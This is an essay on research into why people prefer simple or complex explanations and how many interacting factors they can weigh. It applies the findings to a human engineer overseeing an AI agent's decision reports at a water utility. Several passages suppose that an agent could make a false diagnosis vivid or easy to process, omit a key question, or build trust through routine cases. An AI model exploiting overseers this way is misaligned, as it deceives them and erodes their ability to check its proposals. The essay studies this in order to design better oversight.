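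The most lopsided odds in Lombrozo's 2007 experiment, 1:10 for the single disease against the pair, don't account for the absence of the other diseases. The two common diseases affected 610 and 620 of the 750 aliens. If the diseases are independent, only one or two of the 50 aliens with the single disease (1.6 on average) should have neither common disease, while about 471 of the roughly 504 aliens with the pair should be free of the single disease. The pair alone is therefore about 290 times as likely as the single disease alone.

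So the students who still chose the single disease may have picked an explanation that was true of one or two aliens on the planet, if they took it to mean that the alien had no other disease. But Lombrozo's explanations named only the diseases that were present, and a student could reasonably have read "Tritchet's syndrome" as leaving open whether the alien had other diseases too.

Ignoring absences can't be the whole reason for the simplicity preference, however. A student who ignored them but otherwise reasoned perfectly would have seen odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the pair and chosen it. Lombrozo measured the students' lean towards the single disease relative to those odds, and found a factor of about four. If the students understood the explanations as complete, their error was larger than that factor suggests.

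For the old water network, where the main is cracked in 4% of weeks, the pump is failing in 30% and something has stirred up the sediment in 40%, the sums are:

- A cracked main and nothing else: 0.04 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 1.68%
- Both smaller faults and no crack: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.96 = 11.52%

The odds favor the smaller faults by about 7:1, compared with 3:1 when we ignore absences. In the first version of the example, where all the faults were rarer, counting absences only changes the odds from 2:1 to about 2.2:1.

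The engineer needs different probabilities for different decisions. To decide whether to shut the main, she needs the probability that it has cracked, whatever else is wrong, which is about 26%. Here she is right to leave the other faults open. If the agent tells her that the crack explains everything, the probability that this is true is only about 11%. In 58% of the weeks when the main has cracked, the pump is failing or the sediment is loose as well, because those faults are common. An engineer who accepts the crack as the full explanation may repair the main and still have brown water.

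The studies suggest that adding "and the pump is fine" to the report wouldn't help her much, because participants who read similar statements reasoned as though they hadn't. Describing the healthy pump as a state with its own probability, as with the low-power machines, might work better, though nobody has tried this on engineers. For example, the agent could write that the single-fault explanation requires the pump to be running normally, which happens in 70% of weeks, and the sediment to be settled, which happens in 60%.

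### Why people might ignore absences

One reason to ignore absent causes is that there are so many. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo give the example of Alice, who gets a glass of water because she is thirsty. A complete explanation would also include that she was not watering her plants, putting out a fire or studying refraction. People don't think like this. Ignoring absent causes gives the right answer whenever causes are rare, so the habit seldom leads to mistakes.

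People may also just count the causes in each explanation. One participant called the explanation with two causes less likely because it involved "two separate events as opposed to one single event". Another cited the saying that the simplest explanation is usually correct. Both participants counted the presence of a cause as an event, but not its absence.

Difficulty understanding the word "not" is unlikely to be the main reason for this bias. In the second and third studies, participants wrote their own explanations before they saw any that contained "not", and their explanations showed the same bias.

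### Simplicity as a clue to probability

Ignoring absences is a mistake in working out the odds, but it doesn't explain why people's ratings favour the single cause more when they judge an explanation than when they judge how common the same combination of faults is. In the first clock study, the preference for the single cause was 1.84 for explanations and 0.82 for frequency when causes were rare, and 1.13 and 0.11 when causes were common. Mathematically, the two questions have the same answer, because either explanation guarantees the effects.

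Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, had already offered an explanation for this gap. They propose that people use simplicity to judge how common an explanation is before considering the evidence, how well it accounts for the evidence, and, directly, how probable it is overall. Judgements of explanations would then be more biased than judgements of frequency, because simplicity would affect them both through the prior and directly.

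Their first study gave 233 people Lombrozo's alien diseases without base rates. Some rated how probable each explanation was on a scale from 0 to 100, and others rated how satisfying it was. Everyone then estimated the priors and likelihoods. On average, they gave the single disease a prior of 33% and a likelihood of 81%, compared with 23% and 66% for the pair. Samuel Johnson and colleagues, using different wording, had found the opposite for likelihoods. After a statistical model controlled for these estimates, people still rated the single disease about 27 points higher.

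A second study gave 233 new people the priors and likelihoods, using the numbers that participants in the first study had given. The remaining advantage of the single disease fell from about 28 points to 13 in ratings of probability. In ratings of satisfaction it fell only from 28 to 24, a change that could be due to chance. People seem to rely less on simplicity when they have the priors and likelihoods, but they still find the simple explanation nearly as satisfying. This is a problem for an overseer who approves a proposal once she feels she has understood it, because a report with all the right numbers may improve her probability estimate but barely change that feeling.

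A newer paper, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, disputes much of this. It reports that people's priors showed no simplicity bias and instead leaned towards complex explanations, because people got the mathematics wrong. There were already signs of this in the 2022 averages. If all the diseases were equally common and independent, and each participant had squared their own prior for the single disease, the average prior for the pair would have been about 18%, but participants gave 23%.

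The new studies sometimes found a bias in people's final judgements, but it disappeared when the description of the complex explanation was easier to take in, or after people had seen several similar cases, even though the number of causes had not changed. This suggests that people favour explanations that are easy to process, and that one cause is usually easier to process than two. It would also fit the third clock study, where the high-power and low-power explanations were equally long.

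The evidence here suggests that people use simplicity to judge explanations accurately more than to save time. Participants in *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reported using simplicity more when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to be efficient, and those who used it made slower and more accurate judgements. However, that accuracy depends on the problems. When one cause is usually the right answer, relying on simplicity will seem reliable, so an agent that sends an engineer mostly routine cases could train her to trust it before an unusual case arrives.

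### One cause as the efficient way to get a result

Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison, psychologists at the University of Waterloo, argue that the preference isn't really about explanations. People like to reach goals by efficient means, and using fewer causes seems efficient whether the goal is to explain an outcome or to bring it about. ("Efficient" here means getting a result with less, where in the accuracy study it meant judging quickly.)

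*BRAIN LESSONS*, Rost's blog post for trial lawyers, quotes some of the study's materials. In these materials, Gozo flies turn purple if they eat both alion and balion, or if they eat calion. Some participants chose the most appealing explanation of why a fly was purple, and others chose the most appealing way to turn one purple.

According to the abstract that accompanies Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, seven experiments with 2,820 participants found that, without statistics, people preferred a single cause both as an explanation and as a method. When they learned how reliable or widespread the causes were, the preference often shrank and sometimes reversed, for both explanations and methods. The news summary above the abstract leaves out the reversals, stating that participants "consistently favoured the simpler options".

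In one of the reversals, Tulver rocks turn purple 90% of the time after exposure to ancon and rough 90% of the time after exposure to bancon. After exposure to cancon, they turn both purple and rough 65% of the time. If ancon and bancon work independently, using both produces a purple, rough rock 81% of the time. Rost reports that, with figures like these, people tended to choose ancon and bancon together, both as the explanation for a purple, rough rock and as the method for producing one.

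The pair is the better method, at 81% against 65%, but it may well be the worse explanation. That also depends on how common each exposure is, which the description that Rost quotes doesn't give. If a rock meets each molecule independently with the same probability, and we count the molecules that are absent as well as those present, cancon by itself is the likelier explanation unless that probability is above about 45%. People who chose the pair may have assumed that exposure is common. Or they may have answered a question about why something happened as if it were about how to make it happen, as the efficiency account would predict.

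Pacer and Lombrozo offer another account in which the simplicity preference is not mainly an attempt to judge probability. They suggest that people favour explanations with few unexplained causes because these compactly store what a person needs to predict and intervene. Someone who knows that Hummel's disease gave Treda her other two diseases can look for all three in the next patient, and can treat the source. Their finding that the preference was stronger when the common cause more reliably produced its effects fits this account well, since an unreliable cause is a poor basis for prediction or treatment.

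Preferring a single common cause doesn't prove that people are biased toward simplicity, because a reliable common cause also makes the evidence more probable. Chu, Tenenbaum and colleagues modeled key results from Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments and found that probability alone could explain one form of the simplicity bias.

The usefulness of simple explanations helps explain why people prefer them. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* reviews evidence that trying to explain things leads people to look for patterns and to favour hypotheses that support broad, simple explanations. This helps a person who will meet many similar cases. But the engineer has to find out what went wrong in one district this week, and an explanation that is useful to remember may still be false.

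### What each account predicts for the engineer

These accounts overlap, and several could be true together, but they imply different changes to a decision report. If the engineer relies on simplicity because the arithmetic is hard, stating how often the two smaller faults coincide should mostly correct her judgment, as the equivalent number did for most of Lombrozo's students. If she ignores the absence of faults, that number helps only in part, and she also needs to know how rarely the main cracks without any other fault.

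If simple explanations seem more probable because they are easier to process, the agent could make the two-fault explanation easier to grasp without changing its content, for instance by naming the combination if crews see it often. The same technique would work just as well for a false explanation, so leaving it to the agent is risky.

Only the efficiency account predicts that the number of steps in a repair can affect how probable its cause seems. In the burst-pipe case, repairing the crack takes one step and repairing the two smaller faults takes two. If people judge explanations much as they judge methods, the engineer's preference for a one-step repair could make the crack seem more probable. The engineer should then favor the crack less if a single valve fixed both smaller faults, even though the odds would be the same. An experiment could test this by keeping the causes and base rates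 fixed and varying only the number of repair steps.

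## When do people prefer the longer or more complex explanation?

In a number of other experiments, people have preferred the explanation with more in it. Part of the conflict with the alien and clock studies comes from the word "simple", which can mean that an explanation has few causes, few words or little detail. The agent at the water utility could send the engineer any of these reports:

- The main has cracked.
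- The main has cracked at a joint, so water is escaping faster than the pump can replace it, and soil is washing in through the gap.
- The pump is failing and the sediment is loose.

Both reports about the main cite the crack as the only cause, but the longer one also explains how it produces the low pressure and the brown water. The report about the pump cites two causes in nine words. Lombrozo's experiments varied the number of causes, while most of the studies in which people preferred complexity varied the words or the detail, or changed all three at once.

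### More causes as a sign of a better fit

An explanation with two causes can be more probable than one with a single cause if it fits the evidence much better. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) gives the example of a plane crash that could be due to a failed landing system, or to the wings and the engine both failing. If each part fails independently 1 time in 1,000, a failed landing system starts out 1,000 times as probable as the other two failures together. But suppose that black smoke came out of the engine before the crash, and that a failed landing system would lead to a crash with smoke only 1 time in 10,000, while the wing and engine failures together always would. The odds in favor of the landing system are then 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, so the explanation with two causes is 10 times as probable.

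People seldom know such figures. Johnson and colleagues propose that people instead use the number of causes to estimate both halves of the calculation. Few causes suggest that an explanation was probable beforehand, and many causes suggest that it fits the evidence well. The first rule of thumb favors simpler explanations and the second favors more complex ones (hence "opponent heuristics"), and the situation determines which is stronger.

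Their first study tested both rules on 71 people, using Lombrozo's puzzle with elves instead of aliens and diseases that only "can" cause their symptoms. Some participants judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have the single disease or the pair. They leaned towards the single disease by 2.19 on a scale that ran to 5 in each direction. Others judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms, and they leaned towards the elf with the pair by 1.41.

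Nothing in the puzzle justifies the second lean, toward thinking that two diseases are more likely to produce both symptoms. If every disease produces each of its symptoms 70% of the time, independently, both elves develop both symptoms 49% of the time. The lean was also much smaller when people rated each elf separately from 0 to 10. They gave the elf with two diseases 7.51 and the elf with one disease 7.10. When they rated how common each kind of elf was, they gave 2.95 to the elf with two diseases and 5.53 to the elf with one. And in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's 2022 study, participants thought the single disease was more likely to produce the symptoms. So there is much firmer evidence that people treat few causes as a sign of high prior probability than that they treat many causes as a sign of good fit.

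### Chancy causes and social events

If people use complexity to judge fit, they should use it less when every cause always produces its effects, because the fit is then perfect. Johnson and colleagues gave 66 people the alien puzzle in four versions. In one, the diseases always caused their symptoms. In the others, Morad's disease and the Humel infection each caused their symptoms 90%, 80% or 70% of the time, and the single disease caused them 80%, 65% or 50% of the time, so both explanations still fitted the symptoms equally well. The lean towards the single disease was strongest in the first version, at 3.81, compared with 3.00, 2.50 and 2.48 in the other three.

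Participants may just have noticed that the single disease had the lower percentage. Johnson and colleagues reply that the gap between the percentages kept widening (10 points, then 15, then 20), while the preference stopped falling after the 80% version. This is a fair reply, though the preference fell more than half as much from 90% to 80% as it did from certainty to 90%. In a further experiment, they kept only people who had correctly answered questions about the odds and the independence of the diseases. Those people put the single disease at 76.5% when causes were certain and 70.5% when they were probabilistic, and put the pair at about 50% either way.

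In another study, 99 people divided 100% between explanations with one, two and three diseases. The group told that the diseases "always" caused the symptoms gave the single disease 68% on average, and the group told that they "sometimes" did gave it 63%. Johnson and colleagues compare both figures with a benchmark of 54%, which assumes that each disease is present about 54% of the time. If each were present 10% of the time, the single disease should have been given about 90%, and the participants would have favoured it too little. The study is therefore useful only for the small difference between the two groups.

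Whether people prefer the simpler explanation also depends on the subject. Johnson and colleagues wrote puzzles about physical, biological and social systems and about artefacts such as clocks and robots. In one social puzzle, a volleyball team's good teamwork and positive reinforcement could come either from "collective flourishing" alone or from mutual trust and precision leadership together. One group of 174 people judged either which explanation was more common to begin with or which fitted better, and another 390 people chose the most likely explanation. In the table, positive numbers mean people leaned towards one cause, and negative numbers mean they leaned towards two.

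| Subject | Commoner beforehand | Better fit | Likeliest, causes certain | Likeliest, causes chancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.11 | −0.10 | 2.76 | 2.15 |
| Biological | 0.90 | −0.29 | 2.59 | 2.15 |
| Artefacts | 0.75 | −0.75 | 2.32 | 1.81 |
| Social | −0.08 | −1.00 | 1.81 | 1.22 |

People expect physical events to have fewer causes than social ones, and they prefer explanations that match. Pumps and pipes are physical artefacts, so the engineer would probably still lean towards one cause. She might accept several more readily if the agent were explaining why a crew had missed an inspection.

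But participants in this research did not lean towards two causes when choosing between whole explanations, even for social events, where neither of their separate judgements favoured one cause. Johnson and colleagues suspect that stating the percentages discouraged people from using complexity as a clue. Another possibility is that people directly prefer a single cause, as Vrantsidis and Lombrozo had proposed.

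Uncertainty can also push people towards simpler explanations. *Paradoxical parsimony* (2024) describes computer simulations of how an ideal reasoner would choose between explanations when parts of a system are hidden. The more variables were hidden, the more the ideal reasoner favoured the simpler explanation, and people's judgements followed the same pattern. Not knowing which causes exist may therefore have the opposite effect to knowing that causes work unreliably.

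### Several causes of the same event

The strongest evidence for a complexity preference comes from real explanations. The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* summarises a 2017 study in which Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues took answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum to questions such as why college tuition has gone up. In the study, 235 people each rated one of 24 explanations. People thought explanations were better when they cited more separate causes (a correlation of 0.64) and when they were longer (0.60).

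Zemla's team then wrote two explanations for each of six questions and joined them to make a third. For example, one explanation of why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. The other was that people were living longer and that wealthy couples could pay the fine. Of 90 participants, 75 gave higher average ratings to the joined explanations, and no joined explanation scored worse than either of its parts.

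The joined explanations had more causes but also more words and detail, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of causes. The task also differed from Lombrozo's. Her students had to work out which diseases an alien had, while Zemla's participants rated explanations they were given and may have taken the claims in them for granted. One explanation attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, but the death rate had risen slightly.

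Zemla's team thought people wanted enough causes to make the event seem inevitable. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests, more simply, that people have learned that events like these usually have several causes. For example, someone who knows that a plant needs good soil, sun and water will find an explanation that mentions only the soil somewhat incomplete.

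Liquin and Lombrozo (2019), in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, tested how much depends on the way the causes fit together. Their 544 participants each compared a simple and a complex explanation in one of three arrangements, which a water network can illustrate:

| What the two causes do | In the water network | Preference |
|---|---|---|
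| Each explains a separate effect | The pump lowers the pressure and the sediment colours the water | Strongly for one cause |
| They produce one effect only together | A weak pump and unusually high demand lower the pressure, though neither would do so alone | Modestly for one cause |
| Each is enough to produce the one effect | A failed pump and a closed valve would each lower the pressure | For two causes |

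A second cause makes an event more likely only if the first sometimes fails to produce it. Suppose a failed pump lowers the pressure 70% of the time and a closed valve does so 70% of the time, independently. Together they lower it 91% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), which makes the low pressure 1.3 times as likely as with one fault. But if each fault is present 10% of the time, requiring both divides the prior probability by about ten. A person who prefers the pair here is considering how well the causes would produce the effect and overlooking how rarely they occur together.

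When Liquin and Lombrozo stated base rates and likelihoods that were equal for both explanations, the preference for one cause weakened and the preference for two causes sometimes reversed. Stating the numbers therefore counteracts both biases, which strengthens the case for including the frequency of each combination in a decision report.

People also look more favourably on complex explanations that describe how the causes work. *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments comparing explanations with and without mechanisms, meaning accounts of how a cause brings about its effect. People's preference for fewer causes was weaker when the explanations included mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues argue that people otherwise judge competing explanations by how probable they are, but mechanisms give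 them something else to judge. An explanation with more causes can include more mechanisms, so it gives a greater sense of understanding. This is a problem for an overseer, because a report could give her that sense by describing in detail how a pump fails and how sediment comes loose, without any evidence that either happened.

### Explanations as complex as the event

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, try to reconcile the two sides. They propose that people want simple explanations for simple events and complex explanations for complex ones. On this account, people would want a simple explanation for an alien's two symptoms but a complex one for the growth of China's population.

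Researchers tested whether people want more complex explanations for more complex events, using short accounts of four events, such as a university having a great year. The simple version gave one detail (the university had entered a national top twenty), and the complex version added two more, about graduates' jobs and the grades of new students. In the first study, 286 people rated how complex a satisfying explanation would need to be, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 4.95 for the simple events and 5.59 for the complex ones. Another study kept the number of details at two but sometimes mixed good news with bad. People wanted a more complex explanation for the mixed news (5.67 against 5.15), so the length of the description can't be the whole reason. Both differences were reliable but small.

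The researchers also asked 201 people to write their own explanations. For the complex events, people wrote more words (31 on average, against 26) but hardly any more causes (1.29 against 1.26). Independent raters still found these explanations more complex. Their complexity ratings correlated more strongly with the number of words (0.87) than with the number of causes (0.45).

Then 523 new participants rated how satisfying they found a selection of these explanations. For each extra point of complexity on the raters' scale, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points if the event was complex and by 0.24 if it was simple. Lim and Oppenheimer take this as modest support for matching, in addition to a general preference for complexity. But almost all the explanations cited one or two causes and differed in how much they elaborated on them. The result therefore concerns length and detail, and it doesn't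 conflict with Lombrozo's finding, because someone can prefer a single cause and still want a detailed account of it.

An agent's description of an event also affects how complex the event seems. If the agent tells the engineer about low pressure and brown water, she has two things to explain. If it adds five sensor readings that all follow from the low pressure, the event may seem to need a more complex explanation, although its causes are the same.

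### An AI system as the explainer

In all these studies the explanations came from people. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested explanations from an AI system called Consensus, which applies logical rules to reports and sensor data to detect events such as illegal fishing. Its reasoning takes the form of a proof, a chain of steps from the facts to the conclusion. The researchers built a program that turns the proof into an explanation and can shorten it in three ways, by cutting:

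- restatements and purely logical steps
- the general rules that link facts to conclusions
- background facts

The study recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each participant saw six conclusions about weather or shipping, each with a shorter and a longer explanation side by side, and rated both explanations from 1 to 7.

People mostly preferred the longer explanation. Blom and colleagues compared an explanation that had its restatements and logical steps removed with a shorter one that had a third cut as well. People rated the longer one as more satisfying (6.24 against 4.95), more complete (6.39 against 4.90) and more trustworthy (6.22 against 5.27).

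For example, Consensus classified a ship called the *Sea Witch* as fishing illegally because it was transferring fish to a cargo ship, the *Fox Carrier*, without authorisation. The shortest explanation mentioned that the two ships were in the same place and that the *Sea Witch* had turtles on board. It left out that both had been stationary for over three hours, that the *Fox Carrier* was refrigerated and that they were more than 40 km from shore, all of which the system's definition of an illegal transfer required. Without these conditions, a reader couldn't tell a transfer at sea from two ships passing close together. One of five defence experts who took part separately found the definition especially useful, because "illegal fishing" in the technical sense needn't involve any fish.

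People did not want the restatements and logical steps. The full explanation for a blizzard warning gave the forecast of high winds, repeated it as a consequence of itself, and then combined the winds with the snow, the humidity and the cold one at a time. Participants rated explanations about equally satisfying and trustworthy with or without such steps, and 65% said the full version contained nothing extra that helped. The full version did score higher for detail and completeness in the paper's appendix, although the main text reports no significant difference on any question. The experts also disliked the repetition. In a heatwave warning, participants saw no use in being told that 35 degrees is more than 25.

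Blom and colleagues measured complexity by node simplicity, which counts every cause in an explanation. In their system, cutting a restatement or a general rule removes a link in the chain but none of the facts at the start of it, so root simplicity stays the same. Much of the preference for "complex" explanations in this study is therefore a preference for detail about how the facts lead to the conclusion. It is weak evidence of whether people would rather believe in one fault or two.

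Blom and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured which explanations people liked, not whether the explanations helped them make decisions. It also tested a system whose explanations come directly from its proof, so each sentence matches a step in the reasoning. Readers of a language model's report have no such guarantee, because steps like the ones that made the fishing explanation checkable could be a plausible story added afterwards.

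### What an overseer's liking for a report can show

Sorted by what the researchers varied, the results conflict much less than they first seem to:

| Evidence | What varied | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lombrozo's aliens | Causes | Fewer |
| Johnson and colleagues | Causes | Fewer, less strongly for chancy or social events |
| Liquin and Lombrozo | Causes and how they combine | Fewer, except when each was enough by itself |
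| Zemla's joined explanations | Causes, words and detail | More |
| Lim and Oppenheimer's ratings | Words and detail | More, especially for complex events |
| Blom and colleagues | Steps, rules and background facts | More, but without repetition |

An engineer may dislike a report for a good reason, such as repetition or a missing step between the sensor readings and the crack, so the designers should listen to her complaints about how it reads. Her approval is harder to interpret. She might like a report because it blames a single fault, describes the fault vividly, or has a length that suits the seriousness of the event, and an agent could give a false diagnosis any of these qualities as easily as a true one. Her preferences may also be unstable. Liefgreen and Lagnado, in *The role of causal models in evaluating simple and complex legal explanations*, found that people's preferences between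 competing accounts of the same legal evidence depended on whether they had to draw a diagram of the causes, and on what they drew.

An overseer's liking for a report is better evidence that the proposal is good if she rarely likes reports on bad proposals. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 proposals are good. If she likes 90% of the reports on good proposals and 90% of the reports on bad ones, then 72 of the 90 reports she likes describe good proposals. That is 80%, the same as the share of good proposals overall. If she likes only 30% of the reports on bad proposals, the figure is 72 out of 78, or 92%. Asking overseers which format they prefer can't distinguish these cases. The designers would have to include bad proposals in the trial, each with the most appealing report the agent can write for it, and count how many of those reports she likes.

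## How many considerations can a person weigh at once?

The engineer has to be able to think through what a report contains, whether or not she likes it, and people can only think about so much at once. Psychologists' estimates of the limit, seven items or four, come from people remembering lists, so they don't directly support a rule for report writers such as "give no more than four reasons". An overseer may also have to work out what several facts mean in combination, or add up separate reasons for and against. These tasks become hard at different points, and writing the information down helps with some of them much more than with others.

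### Holding items in mind

Working memory holds and combines information while a person thinks. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in it. Nelson Cowan later argued that the limit is nearer four, usually between three and five, when counted in chunks, which are groups of items that memory handles as one unit. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, give the example 911 007 101 123. A reader who recognises 911 as the American emergency number and 007 as James Bond's number has far fewer than twelve separate items to remember.

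The number of items a person can hold in mind also depends on the material. In an older analysis that Uittenhove and Vergauwe cite, people could repeat back about 7.7 digits, 5.5 words or 3.4 nonsense syllables. Other researchers found that people could hold four or five colours in mind but only one or two shaded cubes.

Part of the disagreement between four and seven is about what to count. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments on the tasks that the two camps use. Cowan's camp often shows people an array of coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then a second array, and asks whether one particular square has changed colour. Someone who has k of the N squares in mind answers correctly about those and guesses about the rest, which gives a simple formula:

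k = N × (share of changes noticed + share of unchanged squares correctly called unchanged − 1)

With 8 squares, a person who notices 70% of the changes and correctly identifies 80% of the unchanged squares has a capacity of 8 × (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) = 4 squares.

The other camp, which follows the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone, teaches people a different key for each of nine visual features, such as red or square. People then see a figure that combines two to eight of the features, usually for five seconds, and press the key for each one they noticed. Five seconds is long enough to look more than once, and Pascual-Leone assumes that someone who can attend to k things at a time looks k times. That person therefore directs k × k units of attention at the figure, sometimes several at the same feature. Under this model, a person with a capacity of five notices about six out of eight features on average.

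Morra and colleagues estimated the same capacity from the key-pressing task whether people saw the figures briefly or for longer, and this estimate was one unit higher than the one from briefly shown squares. They conclude that the tasks use the same capacity, but that carrying out the procedure in the squares task takes up one unit, which Cowan's method doesn't count. When people saw the squares for five seconds, the estimate rose, probably because they had time to group or rename them.

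Grouping has a drawback when someone needs the details again. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) describe a chunk as something that long-term memory stores and working memory points to. One pointer is enough to hold a whole group, but recalling its members may take a pointer for each. An engineer can remember "the usual pump trouble" as one unit, but to check whether it would turn the water brown, she has to recall the details that make it up.

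In all these experiments the material disappears within seconds. Similarly, if the agent phoned the engineer while she was out with a crew and read her the pressure at eight points in the network, she would forget some of the readings before it finished. If the agent texted her the same readings, the limit would hardly affect her, because she could look back at them.

### Working out facts in combination

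Looking back at the facts helps less when they only make sense together. Halford, Wilson and Phillips argued in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998) that storing information and thinking with it are partly separate, and that thinking is limited by how many variables a person must relate to one another in a single step. One of their examples is a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" The day before yesterday was two days ago, so five days after it is three days from now. If that day is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. The question is short and everyone knows the days of the week, but each part of it is of little use without the others.

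Halford and colleagues put the limit at about one relation among four variables at a time, though they call it a soft limit. If a person's choice of restaurant depends only on how much money she has, the relation has two variables, the money and the choice. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when she has plenty of money, there are three. If hunger also makes her extravagant, but only when she isn't really poor, there are four.

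A version of the water decision reaches this limit. Suppose the engineer has to decide whether to start the standby pump, which raises the pressure. This helps if the main is sound, but if the main is cracked, it forces more water out through the crack. However, a crew may already have closed the valves at both ends of the main. Water can then reach the district only through a bypass pipe, so the pump is useful only if the bypass is open.

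| Is the main cracked? | Has a crew isolated it? | Bypass open | Bypass closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Start the pump | Start the pump |
| No | Yes | Start the pump | Don't start it |
| Yes | No | Don't start it | Don't start it |
| Yes | Yes | Start the pump | Don't start it |

The three facts and the decision make four variables. The engineer can't tell whether isolating the main is a reason for or against starting the pump until she knows the other two facts.

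The number of cases doubles with each further yes-or-no fact, because every existing case splits into two. With n facts there are 2^n cases (2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for the pump). If the facts instead contributed separately, she would need only one weight for each and a starting value:

| Yes-or-no facts | Cases if the facts interact | Numbers needed if they only add up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
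| 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested how many interacting factors people can interpret. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience reading the kind of data used in the study. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up results on an everyday topic, with an incomplete description that the participant had to complete to match the bars.

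One topic was cakes. An example of a two-way interaction is that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. Suppose the gap between fresh and frozen is 5 points for carrot and 2 for chocolate, a difference of 3. A third factor, such as icing, might change that difference, so that it is 3 for iced cakes and 1 for plain ones. A fourth factor would change how much icing affects the difference. Each added factor doubles the number of bars and adds another layer of comparison.

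The difficulty might have come only from having more to read. To check this, the researchers compared a three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions, which also needed eight bars in total, and kept the amount of text about equal. They matched the four-way problems with pairs of three-way problems in the same way.

Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems, and on five-way problems participants did no better than guessing. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" from people working on four-way problems. Their confidence also fell as problems became more complex, so they had some idea that they were struggling. Halford worried more about workers who don't stop and instead switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves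 something out.

This is one experiment with 30 people, and it doesn't establish a fixed number for everybody. The participants were probably better at the task than most people, so inexperience with graphs is a less likely explanation for the result. But the data were invented, so knowledge of cakes wouldn't have helped. By contrast, a duty engineer who knows how water moves through her pipes may see at a glance what the pump table takes a paragraph to explain.

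The two papers also count variables differently. Under the 1998 count, the outcome is a variable too, so a four-way interaction involves five variables. The descriptions in the 2005 experiment encouraged people to merge the outcome with one of the factors, treating "the preference for fresh cakes" as a single quantity that the other factors made larger or smaller. A person's ability to manage four interacting facts rather than three may therefore depend on whether the wording lets her merge two of them.

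Halford and colleagues describe two ways around the limit. One is segmentation, which means splitting a problem into steps that a person can take one after another. This helps because overload depends on the most complex single step, however many steps there are. Counting a box of peas, for example, takes many steps but very little thought. In the pump problem, the engineer can first check whether a crew has isolated the main. If it has, she starts the pump only if the bypass is open. If it hasn't, she starts the pump only if the main is sound. Two short questions replace the eight cases, and she never has to consider more than two facts at once.

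The other way is conceptual chunking, which merges several variables into one. The three facts about the pump become a single question of whether water has an unbroken route to the district. This is much easier to think about, but Halford and colleagues point out that merging variables hides the relations between them. An engineer who reads only "route unbroken: yes" can't notice that the agent based its answer on the wrong bypass.

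Segmentation has a similar limitation. Someone has to understand how the facts interact before they can split a problem correctly, and Halford and colleagues think people feel the load most when planning the steps. An agent can do that planning for the engineer. But if it leaves out the question about isolation, the other two will still look sensible, and she will have no sign that anything is missing.

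### Adding up separate reasons

Many decisions don't have this structure. The engineer deciding whether to shut the main may have reasons that each count for the same amount whatever else is true. Suppose she gives 4 points to the risk of soil getting into the supply, 3 to the lost water and 2 to damage to the road. She gives 3 points against shutting the main to the households that would lose their supply, 2 to the long wait for a repair crew and 1 to a school. The total is 9 for and 6 against, so the margin is 3. The margin is how far the considerations for an option outweigh those against it when she counts them all.

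She can do this without thinking about six things at once, because each step requires only the running total and the next reason. If she writes the total down, she doesn't have to remember it. Sixteen reasons would take longer, but no single step would be harder.

She can weigh evidence the same way. Suppose the odds of a cracked main against the two smaller faults are 1 to 3. A listening device picks up a hiss that is six times as probable if the main has cracked, so the odds become 6 to 3, or 2 to 1. Then the crew finds the pump overheating, which is three times as probable if the two smaller faults caused the problem, and the odds become 2 to 3. Again she carries forward a single figure. The method assumes that the findings are independent under each explanation. If two microphones pick up the same hiss, she should count it only once.

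### How much information experts use

People seem to weigh only a few considerations when they rely on their own judgement. Researchers usually test this by giving an expert many cases, each described by several cues (pieces of information that help to predict something), and working out statistically which cues affect the expert's judgements. Experts in a number of fields appeared to rely on only a few. James Shanteau reviewed these studies in *How Much Information Does an Expert Use?* (1992) and disputed the conclusion that experts are therefore poor judges. Novices often use about as many cues as experts do, but he argued that experts know which cues are relevant.

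Statistical analysis can also undercount the considerations a person uses. Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau asked experienced livestock judges to rate breeding pigs. The judges used nearly all of eleven traits when written descriptions varied them independently. When they rated pigs from photographs, only two or three traits appeared to matter, because traits tend to go together in real pigs and the analysis can't separate their effects. Similarly, an engineer who always looks at pressure and flow may seem to use only one of them if the two rise and fall together.

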